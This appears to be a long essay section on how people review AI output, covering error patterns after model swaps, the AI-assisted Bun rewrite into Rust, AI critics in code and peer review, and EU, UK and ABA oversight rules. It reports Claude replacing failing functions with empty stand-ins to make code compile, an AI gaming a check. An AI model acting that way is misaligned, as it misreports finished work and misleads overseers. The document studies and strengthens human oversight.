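A reviewer's result can go out of date even if their ability stays the same, because a new model may make different mistakes. EduPanel tested this by replacing the Gemini model in its system with a GPT model. Overall accuracy barely changed. Compared with the average of the experts' scores, the system was off by 0.85 points with Gemini and 0.87 with GPT.

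The kinds of mistake changed when GPT replaced Gemini. With Gemini, the system overrated qualities that depended on the pictures in a video by an average of 0.67 points, and other qualities by 0.24 points. With GPT, the averages were only 0.06 and 0.02. A reviewer who had learned to distrust Gemini's praise for visual design would have been checking the wrong scores after the change, even though the new system was no more accurate. But some knowledge of Gemini's mistakes would still have been useful, because both versions were too generous about factual accuracy.

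Ghanem argues that organisations should measure error detection again whenever they change the model, its supplier or its additional training. A full test may not be necessary every time. A reviewer who recognises a wrong drug dose will probably still recognise it when a different model produces it, so results for errors that reviewers detect through subject knowledge should stay valid longer than results for errors typical of one model. An employer could repeat the tests for model-specific errors first.

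Measuring a reviewer's catch rate on one AI system may be difficult if the system changes often. A company that replaces its model every three months would never finish a six-month test on any one model. It could combine the results from several models to get a more precise catch rate, but the reviewer might be much worse than that average at catching the current model's errors.

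## When reviewers use AI to do the checking

In most of these experiments, reviewers could read all of the output they had to judge. AI systems can now produce far more than anyone can read, and checking that much output takes skill in directing tests, searches and other AI models. A programmer might catch the mistake in CONFLICTS by reading one function, but nobody can check a million lines of code that way. Very long outputs are therefore the best argument for requiring reviewers to be good with AI tools.

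### A million lines in 11 days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a review of this kind. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. He wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many mistakes in how a program uses memory. Anthropic's Claude did the translation in 11 days, with up to 64 copies working at once and Sumner as the only engineer supervising. The change added just over a million lines, which would have taken him almost 12 days to read at one line per second without a break.

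Sumner relied heavily on Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks of how the program behaves. They are written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run on both versions. He also had at least two more copies of Claude review each change. These copies received the changed code without the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and he told them to assume the code was wrong. One of them found code that would release the same memory twice, although it had compiled without errors.

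Sumner read a lot of the code himself, comparing the Zig and Rust versions side by side, and checked that the AI reviewers were catching real differences. Before he accepted the new version, he confirmed that the test system wasn't skipping any tests.

Much of this was tool skill. Sumner tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448, and when Claude kept making a mistake, he changed its instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. But he needed other knowledge too. When he asked Claude to get the code to compile, it replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. A reviewer who knows that agents sometimes pass a check without doing the work has a reason to look for such shortcuts. Sumner had also written the first version of Bun, so we can't tell from this case how someone with tool skill alone would have done.

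All the tests passed, but the new version broke at least 19 things that used to work, which the team has since fixed. Most of these faults came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the program updated a list inside an assertion. Zig always runs that code, but Rust leaves it out of the finished release. A reviewer who doesn't know this about Rust can't spot the fault by comparing the two versions, because the lines match.

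In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026) asks why anyone should trust these tests when they had let so many bugs through in the Zig version. He is right that they can't reveal a fault they don't cover. But a translation mainly has to preserve what the program already did, and if the new version passes the same tests as the old one, that is good evidence that it does so for the behavior they cover. It is much weaker evidence that the program has no bugs.

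Both writers have an interest in the matter. Kelley leads the Zig project, and Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This supports Sumner's statement that the new version is in everyday use, but it doesn't show how many errors remain.

### Choosing, asking and judging

A reviewer who can't read everything has to choose what to check. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes how the organisers of AAAI, an AI conference, did this when an AI system reviewed the submitted papers. A second model looked for possible problems in those reviews, and the organisers inspected every review it flagged. The second model didn't receive the papers, so it could flag a badly argued review but not one that misreported a paper's results. A reviewer who sets up such a filter needs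 skill with AI tools and enough knowledge of their failures to see what the filter will miss.

Next, the reviewer asks the AI for criticisms or sources. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (Cihan, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o could judge if pieces of code were correct. It was right 68.5% of the time when given a description of the problem the code had to solve, and less often without one. Newer models are better at this, but they still need a description of what the user wanted. An AI checker has no basis for flagging the function in CONFLICTS unless someone specifies that back-to-back classes must stay separate.

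Subject knowledge also helps reviewers ask about missing information. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. Seven of the errors were missed by every system, and Litvak had made all seven by deleting information. In one paper, he had removed the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures. A psychologist who expects such a statement could look for it, or tell the AI to. Litvak didn't test whether more specific instructions would have helped.

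The reviewer then needs subject knowledge to judge the criticisms, and there may be many of them. The best system in Litvak's test caught 71 planted errors but made 512 comments, or about 51 per paper. The papers also had faults of their own, so some of the other comments were probably right, but nobody checked which. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), only about 40% of the issues raised by ChatGPT but not by human reviewers were meaningful.

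*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that explanations from a language model cut the average time people needed to judge a software warning from about 10 minutes to 3. The best method in the study classified about 93% of warnings correctly, so a reviewer who accepted every explanation would still make some mistakes.

A company could split this work between a skilled user who runs the tools and a subject expert who judges what the tools find, though the expert would still need to tell the user what to look for.

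### Deciding when to stop

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, measured how the chance of catching an error rises with the amount of checking. The reviewer, an AI model called Claude Sonnet 5.5, received short briefs that gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, with one wrong figure planted in each brief. It could look up one line of a company's financial statements at a time, and nine lookups covered every line it needed.

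| Lookups allowed | Planted errors caught | Share the formula predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 32% | 28% |
| 3 | 48% | 62% |
| 9 | 100% | 95% |

The formula is 1 − *e*^(−*n*/3.1), where *n* is the number of lookups. It assumes that each lookup catches about 28% of the errors that earlier lookups missed, so the first few catch the most. This curve fitted the results slightly better than a straight line. But Lijo used only 25 faulty briefs for each row, so the true rate behind the 48% could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 67%. The 100% also depends on the task, because a reviewer of a million lines of code can't look up everything.

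The same kind of curve gives a rule for when to stop. Let *q* be the chance that an output contains an error, *k* the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there, *R* the minutes needed to repair it, and *L* the minutes it will cost later if the reviewer misses it. After *V* minutes, the chance that an error is present and still undetected is *qe*^(−*V*/*k*). The chance of finding it in the next minute is roughly that number divided by *k*, and finding it saves *L* − *R* minutes. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute on average, so the reviewer should stop after:

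*V* = *k* ln(*q*(*L* − *R*)/*k*)

(If the result is negative, checking isn't worthwhile at all.)

Suppose an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, and a reviewer who misses it loses 600 minutes. If 10% of outputs contain an error, the reviewer should check each output for about 12 minutes, and will miss an error in about 0.8% of them. A reviewer who wrongly thinks only 1% contain an error will stop checking after less than a minute and miss an error in about 8.5% of outputs.

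Each kind of competence affects a different part of the formula. Knowing how the system fails helps a reviewer estimate how often it is wrong, and knowing the subject helps them estimate how serious a mistake would be. Skill with the tool can help them find errors faster.

Lijo also tested how giving an AI reviewer the wrong error rate affects its checking. The true rate in the 40 briefs was 30%. When the prompt gave this rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When the prompt gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief and left a wrong figure in 22.5% of the briefs. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified only reduced this to 17.5%. The experiment tested only one model and no people, but it suggests that people who direct an AI checker should be careful about telling it that the work is probably fine.

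### People reviewing with AI critics

OpenAI published one of the first large experiments on people who review with an AI critic. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to point out mistakes in code that ChatGPT had written. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into some of the code. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, wrote reviews alone or starting from CriticGPT's comments.

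CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did alone. On code containing ChatGPT's own mistakes, contractors who used CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than those working alone. Their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's but contained fewer invented or trivial problems. The contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, so they helped mainly by judging its criticisms.

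CriticGPT also helped people choose what to check. OpenAI ran it on answers that a contractor had rated flawless, and when it reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer and the criticism. In most of these cases the rating didn't drop much, but in 24% the criticism identified a problem that substantially lowered it. Without CriticGPT, a second contractor substantially lowered the rating of supposedly flawless answers only 6% of the time.

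Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, got less encouraging results from 29 developers who reviewed programs with planted faults. The developers sometimes worked alone, sometimes started from a review by ChatGPT, and sometimes started from a review that named every planted fault. The researchers had written this last kind of review themselves but presented it as automated.

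Newer studies compare people against much better models, but they rarely include people who use those models. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists judged 2,960 criticisms that people and AI systems had made of papers in Nature and related journals. The scientists decided whether each criticism was correct and important, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

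| | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | False criticisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese and colleagues | Least thorough | More thorough | About as thorough as AI alone | Fewest from people alone, most from AI alone |
| Tufano and colleagues | Found 50% of planted faults (median) | Found 42% (average) | Found 50% (median) | No count, but people kept 89% of ChatGPT's points |
| Kim, Yoon and colleagues | 48.2% of criticisms met all three standards (top-rated reviewer) | 60.0% (GPT-5.2) | No such group | More incorrect points from AI than from the top-rated person |
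| Litvak | No such group | Caught 30 to 71 of 100 planted errors | No such group | No count |

Developers who started from ChatGPT's review found no more of the planted faults than developers working alone. They tended to look at the lines ChatGPT had commented on and found few planted faults that it had missed. When the review listed every fault, they usually kept all its points, but every point was correct, so this doesn't show good judgment. They also didn't finish any faster. Tufano and colleagues suggest giving people the AI's review only after they have submitted their own.

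Kim, Yoon and colleagues' results suggest that people and AI could still add a lot to each other's reviews. About a quarter of the AI systems' criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) similarly found that people wrote 80% of the comments about a paper's novelty or the paper as a whole, while AI systems concentrated on technical details. GPT-5.2's high score may partly reflect its instructions, though, since the researchers limited the AI systems, but not the human reviewers, to five criticisms per paper.

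The benefit could disappear if every reviewer starts from the same AI criticisms. In an experiment in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a paper rated it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are far too few to prove anything, but their ratings fit Tufano and colleagues' finding that an AI review narrows where people look.

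### Who checks the checker?

A reviewer who uses AI to check AI output also has to judge the checker. If they use another AI system for that, they have to judge that one too, and so on. The chain seems to end only when a person can judge one of the outputs without AI, and if they could do that with the original output, they wouldn't have needed a checker.

Reviewers can check an AI checker's claims against independent evidence instead of relying on the checker. If it reports that a revenue figure is wrong, the reviewer can look at the company's accounts, however reliable the checker usually is. About half of the people Anthropic interviewed already check this way. In software, a reviewer can run the code on the input that supposedly breaks it.

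This works when the checker reports a problem, but not when it finds nothing wrong, because no single document can confirm that a long report contains no mistakes. To rely on the checker's approval, a reviewer needs to know how often it misses errors, which someone has to measure. If a fraction *q* of the outputs it approves are wrong, the chance that *n* of them, picked at random, are all correct is (1 − *q*)^*n*. For *q* = 1%, this falls below 5% at *n* = 299. So someone would have to check about 300 approved outputs and find no mistakes to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong.

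Tests can do part of this checking, since a passing test shows that the program behaved correctly in that case. Ghanem also recommends analysers, which search code for particular kinds of fault, and mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification. None of these methods relies on a language model to judge the code. But they can only check the program against a written requirement, not whether the requirement is right. If the tests for BILLING don't cover refunds, a function that ignores refunds will pass all of them.

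The chain therefore ends with someone who knows what the output is supposed to do. Sumner could work this out unusually easily because the old version of Bun already showed what the new one had to do. Someone who asks an agent for a new program has no old version to compare it with, so they need more subject knowledge to decide what to test.

### When the checker and the author are similar models

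A second AI opinion is less useful if both models make the same mistakes. Suppose an AI system does 100 tasks, 20 of them hard, and gets 8 hard ones and 2 easy ones wrong. A checker that misses 20% of errors on hard and easy tasks alike would miss about 2 of these 10 errors. A second checker might miss 70% of errors on hard tasks but only 7.5% on easy ones. If someone planted one error in every task, each checker would miss 20 of the 100 on average. But the second checker would miss almost 6 of the first system's 10 errors, because it is weak on the same tasks as that system.

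In Ghanem's formula, the share of outputs with an undetected error is the author's average error rate times the checker's average miss rate, plus the covariance between the two rates, which measures how much they rise and fall together across tasks. For the second checker, that is 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.0375, or 5.75%. People also find the same tasks hard, but Ghanem argues that models with similar training will share even more of their weaknesses.

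There is some evidence that AI models tend to make the same mistakes. In a preprint that Ghanem cites, Ron and colleagues had coding agents write 48 versions of the same program. Many versions failed on the same cases, especially where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. Using the majority answer from three versions still cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Goel and colleagues, whom Ghanem also cites, found that models' mistakes become more alike as they become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself.

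In Litvak's test, running the same model three times didn't uncover any more planted errors, but combining several companies' models raised the number caught from 71 to 91. Adding two commercial review tools brought it to 93. A reviewer who wants a second opinion should therefore get it from a different model. But the reviewer then has to judge every model's false criticisms, which Litvak didn't count.

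Models from different companies can still have a lot in common. In the study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, which used models from three companies, two AI reviewers raised the same issue 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. This suggests that five AI reviewers may be worth much less than five independent opinions. However, it doesn't measure how often the models missed the same errors, and some of the overlap could come from good reviewers finding the same real faults.

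Claude both wrote and reviewed the code for Bun. The reviewing copies started fresh, which probably made them less likely to accept the first copy's reasoning but couldn't give them knowledge that Claude lacked. The tests were a more independent check because they didn't rely on Claude's judgment of the code. To choose a checker that doesn't share the author's weaknesses, a reviewer has to know how both systems fail. Someone who uses only one AI system, however skilfully, has little chance to learn which of its mistakes another would catch.

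## What laws, professional rules and evaluation projects require of reviewers

Employers aren't always free to decide what a reviewer needs to know. The EU and the UK regulate some kinds of review, the American Bar Association (ABA) advises lawyers on their duties when they use AI, and organisations that compare AI systems choose their own graders. Their requirements mostly concern knowledge of the subject, knowledge of how AI systems fail, and the authority to overrule a system. They rarely mention skill at getting good results from a tool, and almost never require anyone to measure how many errors a reviewer catches.

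### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring and credit scoring. These rules would not normally apply to someone who reviews code for a class-booking program.

Article 14, which Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) reprint in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, puts the first duty on the provider, usually the company that develops the system. Article 14(4) requires the provider to supply the system in a form that enables overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The Act doesn't sort these by competence, so the sorting in the right-hand column is an interpretation.

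| What overseers must be able to do | Main competence involved |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for malfunctions | Failure knowledge |
| Remain aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much | Knowledge of automation bias |
| Interpret the output correctly | Subject knowledge, and familiarity with any tools for interpreting the output |
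| Decide not to use the system, or override its output | Authority, and the knowledge to tell when to use it |
| Intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely | Authority, and basic operation of the system |

A credit officer could do all of this without having written a prompt. They would need to know how to stop the system, but not how to get better output from it.

A provider could satisfy Article 14 even if a bank then assigned oversight to someone who understood nothing about the system. Article 26(2) therefore puts a duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the current text, which requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support.

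Article 26(2) doesn't define competence. The natural reading is that overseers must be competent enough to exercise the five abilities in Article 14(4), but neither article sets a qualification, a number of hours or a test.

Article 14 does set one number. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as an image of their face, the deployer can't act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. (The requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.)

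The protection a second reviewer adds depends on how good both reviewers are. If each catches 60% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm a false match 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). If each catches only 30%, both will confirm it 49% of the time. Two people looking at the same blurred photograph will probably make some of the same mistakes, so they would both confirm false matches more often than this. The Act requires two reviewers but doesn't specify what share of false matches either should catch.

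The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It delayed Articles 14 and 26(2) without changing their wording. *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

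Even then, the duties will cover high-risk systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly. A private company could therefore put a recruitment system into service in 2027 and keep using it unchanged without having to appoint a competent overseer under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

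The Omnibus also requires the European Commission to write guidelines on Article 26, so the Commission may explain what "necessary competence" means.

### AI literacy after the Omnibus

Article 4 of the Act covers AI systems in general, including those that aren't high-risk, and has applied since February 2025. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support the development of that literacy. Under the new text, they don't have to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

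The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms (Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*). This could include knowledge of how AI fails, but a person could meet the definition without being able to find an error in a particular output. The definition also doesn't mention skill at getting good results from AI.

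The European Union explains in the Omnibus that a strict duty didn't suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller ones. The change may not matter much for reviewing, because the old wording didn't define a "sufficient" level of AI literacy, and physicians with 20 hours of training in it still did much worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. But an employer can now comply without checking whether its staff learned anything.

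The European Artificial Intelligence Board, which advises on the EU AI Act, must recommend common objectives for AI literacy, and the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply. Either body could describe reviewing more precisely, but the law doesn't require them to propose a test.

### Testing compliance with the oversight rules

An inspector visiting a hospital or bank needs a way to judge whether its human oversight is effective. Langer, Lazar and Baum compare two ways, checklists and empirical tests.

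A checklist turns Article 14 into items such as whether the overseer has been made aware of automation bias, has had adequate training and has a stop button. Checklists take little effort, but they mostly record what the organisation has provided. Anna, the invented reviewer who accepts everything, could pass all three items by attending the training, signing a form about automation bias and having a stop button at her desk, without ever catching an error.

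In an empirical test, overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override the decisions they should. Researchers can plant errors for the overseers to find. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that these studies take a lot of money and expertise, and that results from one workplace may not apply to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the tests, and whether to do so after a system update or a change of staff.

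For some oversight duties, experts don't agree on what counts as an error. The Act aims to protect fundamental rights, including fairness, but fairness has several definitions, and a system can't always satisfy them all at once. For example, a recruitment system might recommend equal shares of men and women, but its recommendations might be right more often for one group. Whether an overseer should flag this depends on which definition the employer has chosen, so nobody can calculate the share of errors the overseer catches until someone chooses one.

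Without concrete standards, organisations may not know whether they comply. Langer, Lazar and Baum think this could discourage small businesses from using AI, while other organisations could claim after the fact that almost any arrangement was the best available. Standards bodies are working on more precise requirements.

Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the two approaches, for instance by running an empirical test when a checklist's result isn't clear enough. I doubt this is the best way to decide when to test, because Anna's checklist would look clear. It would make more sense to require a test wherever a missed error could do serious harm.

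A test would also need a pass mark, which researchers can't derive from the law alone. Langer and colleagues note in their 2025 seminar report that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a normative judgment. A study can show that an overseer misses 30% of wrongful loan refusals, but someone still has to decide whether that is acceptable.

### Meaningful human review in the UK

UK data protection law gives people extra protections when an organisation makes a significant decision about them without meaningful human involvement. A bank can't avoid these rules by having an employee click "approve" on every refusal an AI system suggests.

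The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, publishes guidance for technical and compliance staff called *Human review*. The ICO says reviewers should have "appropriate knowledge, experience, authority and independence to challenge decisions". It doesn't specify whether "knowledge" means knowledge of lending, the AI system or both, and doesn't mention skill in getting results from the system.

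The ICO says reviewers should have the authority to influence senior decisions, and their job descriptions should show whom they report to. They also need a manageable caseload, though the ICO doesn't set a maximum. An employee who has to review 200 loan refusals in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each, however much they know.

To show that its reviewers are competent, an organisation should make sure they have appropriate qualifications and adequate training. It should also log when and why they override the AI system. The log can reveal a reviewer who never overrides the system, but it doesn't show whether an override was right.

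The ICO also expects a test plan with sample sizes, target accuracy rates and acceptable error rates. These mainly concern the AI system's accuracy, and the plan doesn't have to include a target for the reviewer.

The ICO suggests an optional measure that comes closer to testing reviewers, "mystery shopping" exercises with deliberately misleading information. The wording is a little unclear, but the aim is to make sure that the reviewer's input is meaningful. An organisation could plant an error in an AI recommendation and see whether the reviewer objects. The ICO doesn't say how many exercises to run or what result would be good enough.

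Unlike Articles 14(4) and 26(2), the guidance also explicitly covers reviewers who make the output worse. It warns that reviewers can introduce new errors, and tells organisations to have a way to overturn reviewers' decisions. A bank that followed this advice could check a sample of the overrides to estimate how often its reviewers change correct decisions to wrong ones.

The guidance still cites Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has replaced with Articles 22A to 22D. The new provisions make "meaningful human involvement" part of the legal test, but they don't set a level of competence for the person involved.

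### Lawyers who use generative AI

American lawyers are responsible for their work whether or not the AI system they use is high-risk. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024) explains how its existing model rules apply to generative AI. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of the capabilities and limitations of the particular tool they use, and they have to keep up as the technology changes. They don't have to become AI experts, and they can rely on guidance from someone who knows the tool better.

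Under the opinion, lawyers therefore mainly need to know how AI tools fail, on top of the subject knowledge they need to get a licence. The opinion comes closest to requiring skill with the tools in its discussion of supervision. Senior lawyers should make sure their staff are trained in the ethical and practical use of the tools relevant to their work, but the ABA doesn't set a test of what the staff have learned.

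How much a lawyer has to check depends on the tool and the task. The ABA gives the example of a lawyer who uses an AI tool to summarise many long contracts. The lawyer may not have to read every contract if they have already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the originals and found them accurate.

This is a sensible way to save time, but the ABA doesn't say how many contracts to check. If the lawyer checks 20 randomly chosen summaries and finds no mistakes, the tool could still be wrong about 14% of the time, since a tool with that error rate has about a 5% chance of getting all 20 right (0.86 to the power of 20). The method also works only if the lawyer notices mistakes. A lawyer who doesn't realise that a summary has left out an important clause will conclude that the tool is accurate.

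The ABA's opinions are only advice, but courts can punish lawyers who file unverified work. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), eight of the nine cases cited in a filing to a federal court in Wyoming didn't exist. One lawyer had got them from his firm's AI platform, and the judge fined him $3,000. Two colleagues hadn't used the tool, but the judge fined them $1,000 each because they had let their signatures go on the filing without checking it.

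In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for an opening brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from cases were made up. He had used ChatGPT to improve his writing and then run the text through other AI systems to check for errors, but he hadn't read the result before filing it. The court said the lawyer responsible for a filing must personally read and verify every citation, so using an AI checker doesn't remove the duty.

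In these decisions, judges punished lawyers for failing to check, not for lacking ability. A person can search a legal database and find that a case doesn't exist without being good at prompting, or even at law. Recognizing that a real case doesn't support the argument takes more legal knowledge, and a lawyer could read every citation and still miss the problem. The decisions also involve errors that somebody noticed, so they provide little evidence of how well lawyers catch subtler ones.

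### How evaluation projects choose graders

Organisations that compare AI systems choose their graders mainly for subject knowledge.

OpenAI's GDPval (2025) tests AI systems on realistic work from 44 occupations. Professionals from the same occupation compare an AI system's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. OpenAI recruited graders with at least four years' experience in their occupation and required them to complete training and pass a quiz. Graders agreed with one another about 71% of the time.

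For HealthBench (2025), also by OpenAI, 262 physicians helped write criteria for judging chatbots' answers to health questions, and a language model, GPT-4.1, applied them. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's judgments with physicians' and found that in five of seven areas, it agreed with them more closely than the average physician did. This is reassuring about GPT-4.1, but it also means that the physicians often disagreed. Neither project describes skill with AI tools as a condition for choosing its experts.

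Kim, Yoon and colleagues had 45 scientists judge 2,960 criticisms of research papers. They included a paper only if they had a scientist from the same subfield to assess its reviews. The scientists were 23 faculty members, 7 research scientists, 6 postdoctoral researchers and 9 PhD students from 25 institutions, and together they spent 469 hours on the work. The study's main account of its method doesn't mention skill with AI tools as a criterion.

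Matching by subfield was probably a good choice. One of the main reasons the AI reviewers made incorrect criticisms was that they didn't understand the methods a subfield normally uses. A scientist from another field might have made the same mistake.

For 27 of the 82 papers, a second scientist independently judged the same criticisms, which shows how far experts agree. The scientists first judged whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they judged its significance, and if it was at least marginally significant, they judged whether its evidence was sufficient.

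| Question | Criticisms judged twice | Same answer | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the criticism correct? | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| How significant is it (three levels)? | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Is there enough evidence for it? | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Kappa and AC1 both adjust for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance. For both measures, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, both use the formula:

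(*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Kappa and AC1 give such different results because they estimate chance agreement differently. The published figures imply that the scientists called about 89% of the criticisms correct. Two people who gave that answer at random 89% of the time would agree about 80% of the time (0.89² + 0.11²), so under kappa the observed 85.8% is only a small improvement over chance. AC1 puts chance agreement at only about 20% (2 × 0.89 × 0.11), so the same 85.8% looks excellent. Kim, Yoon and colleagues prefer AC1 because kappa can be misleadingly low when almost all the answers are the same.

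The criticisms that a scientist called incorrect are more relevant to catching errors. If the two scientists rejected about the same number, the published figures imply that each rejected about 100 of the 908 criticisms, and that the other agreed with only about 36 of those rejections. Some of these disagreements may have been about wording, because a criticism also had to be clear to count as correct. But even a well-matched expert's judgment is an unreliable standard for testing someone else.

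The one grader that the researchers tested against answers they already had was an AI model, GPT-5.4. They used it to compare 65,704 pairs of criticisms and measure how often two reviewers raised the same issue. They first checked it on 164 pairs that people had labelled. It recognised 87.1% of the similar pairs and wrongly called 3.2% of the others similar.

Knowing these two rates allowed them to correct GPT-5.4's results. If *h* is the share of similar pairs it recognises, *f* the share of other pairs it wrongly calls similar, and *s* the share of all pairs it calls similar, the true share is approximately:

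(*s* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

For example, if GPT-5.4 labels 6% of pairs as similar, the true figure is about 3.3%. An employer could use the same formula to estimate how many AI outputs are wrong from the number a reviewer flags, but only if it has measured the reviewer's catch rate and false-alarm rate.

### Familiarity with a particular system

| Requirement | Competence it names | How a reviewer shows it | Test of error detection |
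|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14(4) and 26(2) | Understanding of the system's limits, interpretation of output, authority | Not specified | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | AI literacy, at no set level | Not specified | None |
| ICO guidance | Knowledge, experience, authority, independence | Qualifications and training | Optional "mystery shopping" |
| ABA opinion and court decisions | Understanding of the tool, and verification of its output | A law licence and a signature on the work | None |
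| Evaluation projects | Subject knowledge | Professional background, and a quiz in GDPval | Comparison with other graders, without a required catch rate |

Under the laws and professional rules, reviewers should understand the system they oversee, but none sets a minimum level of understanding. "Properly understand", "appropriate knowledge" and "reasonable understanding" could mean reading the instructions for ten minutes or using the system for several months. The evaluation projects don't set a minimum either, though their graders usually judge finished work and may not need to know which system produced it.

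AI tools differ too much in difficulty for a fixed number of hours to suit them all. A credit-scoring system that produces one number is much easier to learn than a coding agent that can run commands and edit files. An hours requirement would also measure experience with the tool, which has been a poor predictor of who catches errors.

Regulators could define minimum competence by what a reviewer can do with the system. A reviewer might have to find the record of a decision, recognise examples of the system's known failures, override an output and stop the system. Article 14(4) already lists most of these abilities, but reviewers don't have to demonstrate them.

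The requirements are also vague about how long competence lasts. The ABA expects lawyers to keep up with changes to their tools but doesn't say when to recheck them. None of the rules requires reviewers to practise without AI, so a reviewer could meet the requirements at first and then gradually lose the subject knowledge the job depends on.

The AI Act requires companies to share what they know about how their AI systems can fail. Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk system must give deployers instructions that cover the limits of the system's performance and the known or foreseeable circumstances in which it may create risks. The Omnibus adds that when a company turns another provider's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must generally inform that company of "known limitations and failure modes" where relevant. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26(2) requires anyone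 to test whether the person overseeing the system can recognise those failures.
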